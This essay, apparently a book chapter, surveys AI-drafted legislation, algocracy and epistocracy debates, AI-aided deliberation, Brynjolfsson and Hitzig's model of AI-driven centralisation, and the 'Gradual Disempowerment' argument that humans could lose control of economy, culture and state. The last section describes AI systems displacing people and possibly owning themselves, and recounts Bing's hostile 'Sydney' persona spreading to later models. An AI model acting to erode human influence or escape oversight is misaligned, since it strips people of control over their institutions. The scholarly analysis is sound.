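In practice, members can usually propose amendments. If anyone can propose $100, that amount beats every alternative and the drafter's advantage disappears. But writing a good amendment to a long bill takes time and expertise, and members who lack them may have to accept or reject the draft as written. AI could make this easier, and a member of a small party who cannot afford a team of lawyers might produce a rival bill in an afternoon. The effect of AI drafting on a parliament therefore depends partly on whether every member has it or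 only ministers do.

The model also assumes that the drafter wants a particular outcome. Gemini has no obvious stake in the benefit, so its power passes largely to whoever writes its instructions. If the instructions are vague, the amount may depend on what its training makes most likely rather than on anyone's choice. The parliament could ask for several drafts with different aims and a list of the options the software considered and dropped, but it would still have to find time to read them.

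### The threat of algocracy

Even if AI drafts are excellent and improve the laws, using them may threaten legitimacy, the moral right to make decisions that others must obey. Danaher, who also described the severance problem, raises this worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) about *algocracy*, a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. He thinks legitimacy depends partly on whether people can participate in a decision and understand the reasons for it, as well as on how well it turns out.

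Danaher distinguishes the concern that governments may collect and use people's data without their knowledge (*hiddenness*) from the concern that the reasoning behind a decision may be too complex for people to follow (*opacity*). He concentrates on opacity because consent and privacy laws would not fix it. A woman could agree to every use of her data and still not know why the system raised her taxes.

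Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would give up whatever benefits the algorithms bring. Or they could accommodate the algorithms, for example by having people review the results, making the systems easier to interpret or improving human abilities. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value. Evidence from job centres and military targeting supports his doubts about human review, at least as institutions have usually practised it.

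One objection to Danaher's argument is that government is already opaque. Few citizens could explain their country's tax code, and most have never helped write it. But some people can explain it, including the officials who wrote it and the opponents who want to change it, so a citizen can ask someone she trusts. The threat Danaher describes becomes more serious if even experts can't say why a law takes the form it does. Software that wrote clear laws, with reasons experts could check, might make government less opaque than it is now.

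### Why being right does not make anyone the ruler

Danaher models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund breaks the case for rule by the wise into three claims:

1. Some political decisions are better than others by a standard that does not depend on who made them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions those are.
3. The people who know better should therefore have authority over the rest.

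Estlund grants the first two claims but rejects the third. A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to make him eat it. Expertise gives someone authority only if there is a further reason why others must obey. Estlund holds that this reason has to be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise, so no group can justify its rule to all of them by claiming superior wisdom.

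Suppose a machine's laws turn out well 90 times in 100 and parliament's 70 times. On Estlund's account, the machine's record would be a good reason to listen to it but would not entitle it to rule.

He objects that the best-educated citizens may share hidden biases that outweigh their knowledge, and that it is insulting to tell some citizens they are less fit to rule than others. A machine that ruled everyone would avoid the second objection because it would not rank one citizen above another, though it might well have hidden biases of its own.

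But someone has to decide what "turning out well" means. A law that raises incomes and weakens religious schools is a success by one reasonable standard and a failure by another. Someone, perhaps the engineers who built the test, must have settled such disputes before the figure of 90 per cent could be calculated. Citizens who rejected their standard could reasonably deny that the machine was better.

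The argument is weaker where people share a standard. Nearly everyone wants a flood barrier to close before the water arrives, and a parliament could let software operate it. The software's authority would then come from parliament, which could withdraw it. Estlund's argument allows this delegation, but it rules out the idea that making better decisions would give a machine authority over parliament.

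Estlund's own theory also gives his opponents an argument. He imagines a flight attendant who, after a crash, tells a passenger to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Estlund thinks the passenger would be wrong to refuse her authority, and that she has it even if he refuses. If a machine could prevent a famine that parliament would otherwise cause, someone could similarly argue that citizens would be wrong to refuse its rule. The analogy is strongest in an emergency, when no one disputes the aim and there is no time to discuss the means, but most legislation is not made in those conditions.

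### The right to competent decisions

Instrumentalists think that we should judge political arrangements by their results. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends a related principle, that people have a right not to be subjected to important decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He compares voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man without listening to the evidence, he would have a serious complaint, even if they all had an equal vote.

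His principle makes a strong case against parliament if the machine has the better record. Out of 100 laws, parliament would pass 30 bad ones and the machine would pass ten. The people harmed by parliament's 20 additional bad laws could ask why they should suffer so that their neighbours can take part in politics. Some of them would be children or foreigners, who have no vote to lose if the machine replaces parliament.

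Brennan also argues that a vote gives an individual almost no power. The chance that one vote decides an election with millions of voters is tiny, so a citizen who lost her vote would keep nearly all her influence. But voters together can remove a government. If a machine took over from parliament, the public would lose nearly all its power, even though each citizen might lose very little.

He has himself defended a scheme that comes close to rule by machine. The government would ask citizens what they want, test their political knowledge and record facts such as their age and income. Statisticians would then estimate what the public would want if it were better informed, and the government would act on the estimate. This treats citizens more fairly than rule by an elite, because everyone's answers count. But suppose 60 per cent of people oppose a trade treaty, and the statisticians calculate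 that 55 per cent would support it if they knew more. The treaty would pass, and its opponents could win next time only by changing the estimate.

Instrumentalists and democrats can agree about the cases so far, because an instrumentalist needs evidence of better results to justify using AI. Albania has published no evidence to support Rama's promise, and Zerzan told his staff that the department didn't need even "a very good rule". Someone who believes in a right to competent decisions has especially good reason to object to the department's plan.

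Estlund also cares about results. He would not want laws made by coin toss, even though a coin toss treats everyone equally. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance, and better than other arrangements that all reasonable people could accept. He and Brennan disagree about whether a more accurate system may rule people who reasonably reject the claim that its judgement is better. Showing that an AI is more accurate would not settle that disagreement. Instrumentalists, who judge governments by their results, also have reason to want a way to remove a ruler that starts to fail, and elections provide one.

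### AI that helps people deliberate

AI can also help citizens work out together what they want, without replacing their judgement. The best-known experiments used the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that political decisions should rest on free and equal discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, October 2024). Its language model is now several generations old.

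The experiments put British participants in small groups and gave them a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. They worked as follows:

1. Each person wrote down her opinion privately.
2. The machine wrote several possible statements for the group.
3. It predicted how each person would rank the statements, and combined the predictions to choose which to put forward.
4. The participants rated and criticised the leading statement.
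5. The machine revised it in light of their criticisms, and the participants chose between the versions.

In all, 5,734 people took part. Some groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator. They preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many people changed their views during the process, and views within groups tended to converge. Successful statements followed the majority but included dissenters' criticisms. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

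The preference was modest, since people would have chosen the machine 50 per cent of the time if they had been indifferent. The human mediators were ordinary participants paid to write good statements, and a professional might have done better. Agreement also does not show that a statement is right, because people may agree on something vague.

These groups had much more control than the parliament that can only accept or reject a draft. The machine began from what they had written, they could object to its wording, and their preferences determined which version won. But the researchers chose the questions, and the answers had no binding effect. The participants also never spoke to each other. Two neighbours who argue about the voting age in person may learn how to settle their next dispute, which they would not learn if a machine settled this one for them.

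A larger exercise with real consequences took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Local leaders asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years, using Polis, a website where people submit short proposals and vote on each other's. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and voted more than a million times. Jigsaw, the Google unit that studied daily chatbot users, supplied AI to group and summarise the results.

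Unlike members of an assembly, the participants here chose to join and did not meet to hear evidence or question each other. The officials who had asked for the ideas were also free to ignore them. But the officials could hardly have read 4,000 proposals closely, so the summary could influence which ones they considered. An AI summary that left out a popular idea could have kept officials from considering it, just as the drafter keeps voters from choosing $100 by leaving it off the ballot. However, the residents had voted on each proposal separately, so anyone with the data could check the summary against the votes.

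## Whether AI makes central planning efficient: Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

People outside government make most of the decisions in a market economy. Shopkeepers choose what to stock, farmers choose what to plant and managers choose whom to hire. In the 1930s the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a central planner with enough information could direct these decisions efficiently by setting prices and production targets. Friedrich Hayek answered that no planner could ever have the information. His answer became a standard defence of letting people make their own economic decisions. If AI can gather and use what those people know, that defence becomes weaker, and so does the case for letting a company's branch managers decide for themselves.

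### Why Hayek trusted the person on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) distinguished scientific knowledge, the best of which a panel of experts might hold, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or where a machine is standing idle. Nobody can hold all of this second kind. Millions of people each know a little of it, and what they know is often incomplete or contradictory. They can use what they know only if they make, or help to make, the decisions that depend on it.

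Reporting everything to the centre would not solve the problem, because statistics leave out details that matter. Suppose a planning board learns that a district has 10,000 roof tiles. The figure counts together tiles of different colours, in different villages, some of them cracked. A builder who has seen them knows which roofs they will fit. Reports also go out of date. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, for example when one supplier fails to deliver and another has to step in at once.

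Some knowledge never gets into a report because the person who has it can't put it into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and his past behaviour, but she could not list these clues.

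The "man on the spot", as Hayek called him, also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices summarize it for him. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises and canning factories use less. Their managers don't need to know which happened.

Hayek compared planning with competition by asking which would make fuller use of what people know. By that test, central planning would be better if a planner could use this knowledge more fully than competition does. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that neither Hayek nor his ally Ludwig von Mises proved that central planning is impossible in principle, which helps explain why AI has reopened the debate.

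### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model the question within a firm and then draw conclusions about the economy. They use Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore's theory of property rights. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the cases the contract leaves out. Aghion and Tirole call this right to decide formal authority.

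One of their examples is a café franchise with two local managers and a headquarters. The model has three steps:

1. The three parties agree who will own the cafés. Under central ownership, headquarters owns both. Under local ownership, each manager owns hers.
2. Each party puts effort into the business at its own expense. A manager might learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort, so nobody can be paid directly for it.
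3. The cafés earn money, and the three parties divide it.

They divide it by the *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory that gives each party the average of what it adds. We can imagine the three arriving at a negotiating table in random order, each receiving whatever its arrival adds to what those at the table can earn. The two managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters. Each manager arrives before headquarters in three of the six possible orders, second, just after headquarters, in one, and last in two.

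| When the manager arrives | Chance | What she is paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 1/2 | What she adds by herself |
| Second, after headquarters | 1/6 | What she adds in partnership with headquarters |
| Last | 1/3 | What she adds when everyone takes part |

All three always end up working together, whoever owns the cafés. But ownership determines what each party could earn if the talks failed, since a manager who owns her café can leave and take it with her. That in turn determines how much each party gains from its own effort.

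The model has two key numbers. The first, λ (lambda), measures the gain from coordination. If a manager's effort adds $60 when one café is available, it adds λ times $60 when headquarters can run both together, so a λ of 1 means that coordination adds nothing. The second, α (alpha), is the value of a manager's effort when she runs her café alone, as a share of its value when she runs it with headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

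### Knowledge that only the manager can use

Like Hayek, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig first assume that a manager cannot pass on her local knowledge and that her café earns nothing without it. If an extra hour spent learning about the neighbourhood adds $60 to what her café can earn with headquarters, and α is 0.2, then the hour adds $12 when she works alone. We can ignore the last row of the table because she adds the same amount under both kinds of ownership when everyone takes part.

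If headquarters owns the cafés, the manager has nothing to run alone, so her return on the hour is a sixth of $60, or $10. Owning the second café doesn't help headquarters coordinate with her, because that café is useless without the other manager's knowledge. If she owns her café, she gets the same $10 plus half of $12, or $16 in total. Headquarters has the same incentive in both cases, because it cannot run either café without that café's manager.

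Local ownership therefore produces a larger surplus (earnings minus the cost of everyone's effort). All three parties tend to make too little effort because each receives only part of what its effort adds. Giving the managers a stronger incentive without weakening anyone else's therefore increases the surplus. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call this result Proposition 2 and present it as a formal version of Hayek's argument.

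### Knowledge that headquarters can copy

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI makes managers' knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper records into searchable data. It can learn skills that experts struggle to describe by studying transcripts and other records of their work. It can also find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no person could have spotted. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that executives at Walmart's headquarters, with machine learning and detailed data from its tills, may now know better than the shopkeeper.

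If headquarters owns both the cafés and the knowledge needed to run them, it can coordinate them even if one manager walks out. The other manager's hour is now worth λ times $60 in partnership with headquarters, and she gets a sixth of that, or $10 times λ. If she owned her café, she would get $10 plus half of what she could add alone, which comes to $10 plus $30 times α. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

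λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, because it can then earn something from them without either manager. So if λ is above the threshold, all three parties make more effort under central ownership and the surplus is larger (Proposition 1).

| α | λ must exceed | Manager's return if she owns her café | Her return if headquarters owns both and λ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
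| 0 | 1.0 | $10 | $20 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | $16 | $20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | $25 | $20 |

A λ of 2 is enough to make central ownership better when α is 0.2, but not when α is 0.5. At the higher α, the manager has less reason to learn about her neighbourhood once headquarters owns her café.

Central ownership may still be better in that last case. Headquarters would make more effort, and this could be worth more than the effort the managers withdrew, particularly if headquarters was investing in something that every café used. The condition is therefore sufficient for central ownership to be more efficient, but not necessary.

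The result also depends on the manager's effort remaining valuable after headquarters has copied what she knows. The model has only one round. If there were another and headquarters kept what she learned, it might need her less, and she might foresee this and stop learning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn in their conclusion that people may lose bargaining power and have less reason to acquire skills. In their equations, this happens to the managers only when λ is below the threshold.

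### How much headquarters can handle

Moving knowledge to headquarters achieves little if nobody there can take it in. The economist Herbert Simon called this limit *bounded rationality*, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that a person's conscious reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second. They therefore extend the model to a headquarters with any number of cafés, N, of which it can process only K. It gains from coordination only in the cafés it processes. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is better when

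λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If headquarters can process 10 of them, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as valuable to meet the condition. The threshold falls to about 2.4 if headquarters can process 50, and to about 1.2 if it can process all 100. AI makes central ownership more attractive here by raising K, even if it doesn't change the gain from coordination or the managers' abilities.

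This version of the formula covers only the cases where headquarters owns all 100 cafés or none. A headquarters that could process information from only 10 cafés might do better to own those 10 and leave the other 90 to their managers.

The model also treats headquarters as a single decision-maker. Its executives are no better at reading reports from 100 cafés than the benefit official was at reading 240 files. If software reads the reports and proposes what each café should sell, the executives gain the managers' formal authority, but the software may have the real authority. Centralising decisions would then reduce the managers' control by more than it increased the executives'.

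### Cookies, Walmart and the evidence so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Their most striking example of lost autonomy dates from the 1980s, when the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system to forecast each shop's customers and tell its staff when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the chain's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

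Walmart linked all its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Managers at the centre, each responsible for a category of goods, came to decide exactly which items every shop would stock and in what quantities. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also collect figures on American retailing as a whole:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Four largest firms' share of retail | Under 15% in the 1970s | Over 40% by 2025 |
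| Retailers with fewer than 100 employees, share of spending | Over half in 1982 | About a quarter in 2017 |
| Single-shop businesses, share of sales and employment | About half in 1977 | About a third in 2007 |

Other American industries have also become more concentrated since the late 1990s, though by less. Firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow, mainly in sales rather than staff.

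This evidence supports the prediction about concentration better than the one about autonomy, because a firm's size doesn't determine how much discretion its staff have. A chain with a thousand shops could let every manager choose her own stock. Most of the changes came before modern AI, and some may have other causes, such as investors buying and merging small firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. They suggest that researchers test directly whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers.

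### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage in some decisions, at least for a time. A person may be better at reading a customer's face or handling a rare case on which there is little data. Even if AI made every decision, some systems would have to decide on the spot because signals take time to travel. A rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth before it avoids a rock. Laws may also require a human decision or prevent a company from pooling data, and people may prefer a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think these cases will make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they accept that the transition could be long and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times.

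They also concede that AI can move knowledge outwards, from headquarters to local managers, which may make local ownership practical where it was not before. Goldfarb makes this a main objection in his published comment, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He points out that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, such as how to market its products and run its supply chain, is already at headquarters, while local managers follow a manual for much of what they do. A restaurant owner with powerful AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a franchise.

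In the model, this would raise α. Suppose AI doubles the value of coordination, λ, from 1.5 to 3 but also raises α from 0.2 to 0.8. The threshold then rises from 1.6 to 3.4, so λ is still below it. Whether AI favours the centre therefore depends on how much it improves coordination compared with how much it helps people to manage alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons to expect large gains from coordination, but they don't measure either quantity.

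Goldfarb cites some evidence that AI helps people to work without a team. In one experiment, individuals with AI did as well at an innovation task as teams without it. He also expects powerful AI to spread quickly, as earlier computing did, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. Using a chatbot is only weak evidence that someone could run a business with it, but such wide use suggests that large companies will not be the only ones with the technology.

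He adds that coordination doesn't require common ownership. Millions of small sellers use Amazon's marketplace or Shopify for payments and deliveries but decide for themselves what to sell. How independent they are depends on the platform. A seller who can't reach her customers anywhere else may have to accept whatever fees and search rankings the platform sets, even though she owns her business.

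Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that one person with AI could run a billion-dollar company. Goldfarb replies that such a company could equally be an example of radical decentralisation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a single owner would make decisions that thousands of employees used to share, but if many people could start such companies, more people could challenge the largest firms.

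In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe two other chapters from the same volume. One argues that large corporations will lose some of their advantages when any new firm can use expert-level AI. The other finds that the high fixed costs of AI, and the value of data, push the AI industry towards concentration. Both could be right, in which case thousands of independent cafés might depend on three or four companies for the software that helps to run them.

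### Knowledge that nobody has yet

These replies mostly accept that the relevant knowledge already exists and discuss where it should go. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, argues that markets also create knowledge. If a stranger asked her what she would pay for a can of sparkling water, she might not know. She would find out at an airport, with a free drinking fountain nearby, or after a five-mile walk in the heat. Software could not have copied her answer beforehand, because she didn't have one yet.

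Kiesling was responding in 2023 to the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom she accused of treating Hayek's argument as one about computing power. Her point also challenges Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's assumption that local knowledge is an asset that one party can hand to another. A planner who replaced markets would have fewer real choices to learn from.

A planner could respond by running experiments. Headquarters might charge $3 for a coffee in ten cafés and $4 in ten others to learn what people will pay. This would create new knowledge without independent owners, and large retailers could do it on a scale no single café could match. Experiments work less well when nobody at the centre has thought of the important question, or thinks it worth asking.

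Cosmos Institute illustrates this with Sony's Walkman. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, launched it in 1979 although his colleagues objected and market research had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. More data of that kind would not have helped, because people came to want the Walkman partly by seeing it. But Morita overruled his subordinates, so the story is a poor argument for local autonomy within a firm. It does support having many separate firms, since a less adventurous head of Sony could have stopped the Walkman at Sony but not at a competitor.

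According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein draws on a later essay by Hayek to argue that AI will struggle to predict any system whose parts influence one another. An economy is such a system, but shopkeepers and investors can't predict it reliably either, and a planner would need only to do better than they do. The stronger argument for markets is that different people can act on different predictions and those who are wrong lose mostly their own money, whereas a single planner's mistake harms everyone.

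These arguments are strongest against planning an entire economy. As one reader replied to Cosmos Institute, society could become far more centralised without going that far. For example, a head office could take over ordering milk for 1,000 cafés without being able to foresee new products like the Walkman.

Central planning would, however, need a continuing supply of local knowledge, and in the model of knowledge collapse, accurate AI advice discourages people from learning. The MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) adds that the decline in knowledge has a tipping point, because people maintain general knowledge only while the stock of it stays above a critical level.

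*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) also finds that better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare. This suggests that headquarters can make managers' learning more useful by using its software to pass each manager's discoveries on to the others. If headquarters instead uses it to tell them all what to do, they have less reason to discover anything, and its own information may gradually go out of date.

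### Power and the limits of surplus

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralising economic decisions could centralise political power. Large firms can spend more on lobbying, and firms whose AI selects and summarises the news can influence what the public hears. If AI also weakens people's reasons to get an education, fewer may take part in politics. They think the severity of the problem will depend less on centralisation itself than on whether the people in charge are accountable. They list possible safeguards, such as citizens' assemblies and rights over personal data, without endorsing any.

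Acemoglu (2023) had put the danger more strongly in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, two years before the model appeared. He granted for the sake of argument that AI might do all the calculation a planned economy needs. But the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s happened because Stalin took as much grain from the region as he could, not because he calculated badly. He had enough information to do this, and better software might have helped him find more grain to take.

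The model cannot represent this case, because its three parties begin by agreeing who will own the cafés, and they share the proceeds by a formula that rewards what each contributes. Ukrainian farmers had agreed to nothing and could not bargain. Goldfarb has doubts about drawing sweeping conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm, though he leaves it to others to assess that step. A franchise manager who dislikes head office can look for another job, whereas people who dislike a national plan would have to leave the country to work elsewhere.

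Acemoglu doesn't think private ownership is enough to prevent centralisation. The leading AI companies are themselves in the business of centralising information, and much of humanity may end up getting its information from the same model. He agrees with Hayek that decentralisation is desirable, but thinks it may now require regulation, which many of Hayek's admirers oppose.

Even within a firm, a comparison of surpluses leaves out how much managers value running their own cafés. Suppose central ownership would earn the three parties an extra $10,000 a year, but each of the two managers would give up $6,000 a year to keep running her own café. If we count those preferences, local ownership is better by $2,000. The model has no term for them because the only cost it includes is effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig could add one, but it would measure only the managers' well-being, and Sen would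 count their agency separately.

In the model as it stands, a manager's loss of control lowers the surplus only if it leads her to make less effort. In the example with α at 0.2 and λ at 2, her return on an hour's effort rises from $16 to $20 when headquarters takes over her café. She therefore works harder, and in the model the whole change is an improvement, even though she no longer runs the café.

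## The argument that a rich society could lose control of its institutions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, even if no AI system ever rebels. People could get richer while this happens, just as a café manager can earn more after headquarters takes over the running of her café. But humanity's loss of control would go further than the manager's, because there might be no people in control at the centre either.

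We can set out their argument in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from all of it.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
3. AI will come to fill these roles better or more cheaply, and competition will push firms and governments to use it.
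4. Once institutions no longer need people, votes and purchases will be too weak to make institutions serve them.
5. Losing influence over one institution will speed up the loss of influence over the others.
6. People could therefore lose their influence permanently, without any sudden advance in AI.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that states have seized property and committed genocide. But those states still relied on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to support basic human needs. The researchers think we underestimate how much this reliance protects us, because no society has ever been without it.

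### The economy

Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to be paid, and she can pay them because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent for over a century. People also use their economic power deliberately, for example by going on strike or refusing to work for a company they think harmful. Both put less pressure on a company that can use AI instead of workers.

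Firms have other reasons to replace people. They can copy software in minutes but need years to train a person. They pay social security contributions for an employee but not for a program. A firm that expects AI to do its accounts in five years also has little reason to train accountants now, so it will have fewer of them and will need the AI more.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work given enough computing power, or *compute*, and compute kept growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a *bottleneck*, meaning that its price would rise without limit if the economy kept growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is *supplementary*, meaning that the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo shows that machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If people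 alone produced energy, it would become so scarce as the rest of the economy grew that using compute to produce it would become profitable. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the extra compute it would take to replace every worker, and A is what a unit of compute produces. Workers together earn A × H, so labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). As Q grows, this share tends to zero. But wages don't, because each worker still saves the economy some compute. If people keep some supplementary work to themselves, their share is even lower than the formula gives.

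Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, a cross-section of them could go back to producing things the old way, and total output would rise. In a competitive economy, people would already have taken that opportunity.

Suppose workers earned 80 in total before AI and earn 100 afterwards.

| Stage | Wages | Income from compute | Labour's share | Output lost if half the workers strike |
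|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Early | 100 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| Later | 100 | 900 | 10% | 5% |
| Much later | 100 | 9,900 | 1% | 0.5% |

Workers are 25 per cent better off at every stage after AI arrives, but their strikes do less and less damage. Restrepo says the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in the economy he describes "we would not be missed". In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) call this a decoupling of economic growth from human labour.

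The model describes a distant limit and gives no date for it. Restrepo puts the economy's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of all our computers. But he cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would leave human brains with a negligible share of the total.

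His result supports the claim that the economy could stop needing workers. The model alone shows power moving from workers to the people who own the compute, so it doesn't show that people would lose economic influence altogether. If every citizen owned an equal share of the compute, citizens would receive nearly all the income and could spend it as they liked.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires that owners lose control too. They expect owners to leave investment and hiring to systems that act too fast for anyone to follow, and suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. They also cite an argument that owning capital doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly, since England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example doesn't show that all owners could lose control to machines, because the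 aristocrats were displaced by other human owners.

### When people would be richer, and when they would be poor

Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people keep their wealth but control a shrinking part of the economy. Suppose a country's people spend 100 a year in an economy of 150, and later spend 300 a year in an economy of 30,000. They are three times as rich, but their share of spending has fallen from two-thirds to 1 per cent. They can buy better food and medicine than before, but if they want to keep a valley as farmland and AI companies want it for data centres, the companies can easily outbid them.

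In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. This could happen if people and machines compete for land, energy or raw materials. Suppose a family earns $4,000 a month and spends $1,500 on food, rent and heating. If its income rises to $6,000 but the cost of these necessities rises to $7,500, the family can't afford them, however cheap software and entertainment have become.

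Restrepo's guarantee about wages doesn't rule this out, because it depends on compute and labour being the only scarce resources. If farming also needs land, workers who tried to go back to farming the old way would have to compete with data centres for it. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and land. He also shows that total income from wages and land would still rise. That would help families that own land, but families that rent might need state support.

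The guarantee also covers workers only as a group. When machines learn the last task that required a particular skill, the wages of people with that skill can fall suddenly even as total wages rise. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the earnings. Either policy could prevent poverty, but people would rely on whoever controlled the payments.

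### Culture

Ideas, stories and customs have always needed people to spread them, a process Kulveit and colleagues compare to evolution. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads partly because it helps the people who adopt it. Harmful ideologies spread too, but one that destroyed its followers would eventually have no one left to spread it. AI could remove this limit if it created ideas and passed them on without people.

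They give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the data that companies used to train later models. Some models from other companies could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This is only weak evidence that culture could function without people, because the harm was small and it was mostly people who spread the personality, which they found fascinating.

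Human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have new ways to make and share traditional art but remain marginal in the countries where they live. People might likewise make more music and films than ever, while AI produces most of what they hear and watch.

It is harder to say what people would lose in culture than in the economy, because culture shapes what they want. A woman who prefers an AI companion to her neighbours may be choosing freely, or the companion may have taught her to prefer it. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Societies took decades to learn how to handle spam and addictive social media.

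### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers has reason to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army has reason to extend political rights. They add that investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies.

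People who work for the state can also refuse its orders. A ruler who tells soldiers to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey, especially if their families might be in it. A ruler who controlled autonomous weapons would not have this worry, and better surveillance could let him stop a protest before it started.

Workers may also have less influence as taxpayers. Wages remain positive in Restrepo's long run, so Agrawal and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they write that "traditional labor income taxation simply cannot function" there. A 30 per cent tax on the workers in the table above would raise 30 at every stage after AI arrives. But that revenue would fall from 15 per cent of output to 0.3 per cent, so a government that could tax compute would have little reason to fear a tax revolt.

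Such a government need not be cruel. Crime and corruption might fall and public services improve. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Citizens would keep formal authority over the government, but their votes might have little effect on what it did.

### How one loss could speed up the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when one institution corrects another, as people usually hope it will, the problem may simply move from one to the other. Suppose companies replace their workers, and voters have the government tax AI companies to pay everyone $3,000 a month. Nobody is poor, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it stopped paying people who joined protests, they would have no wages to live on.

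Other remedies carry similar risks. A state that regulates AI-generated media to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear. Giving voters more power over the state makes it easier for manipulative media to affect policy. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use those profits to lobby against any restriction, as tobacco companies did for decades.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, though new technologies have often provoked it. In one small example, campaigners, auditors and judges all challenged Poland's software for sorting the unemployed, and the government abandoned it after five years.

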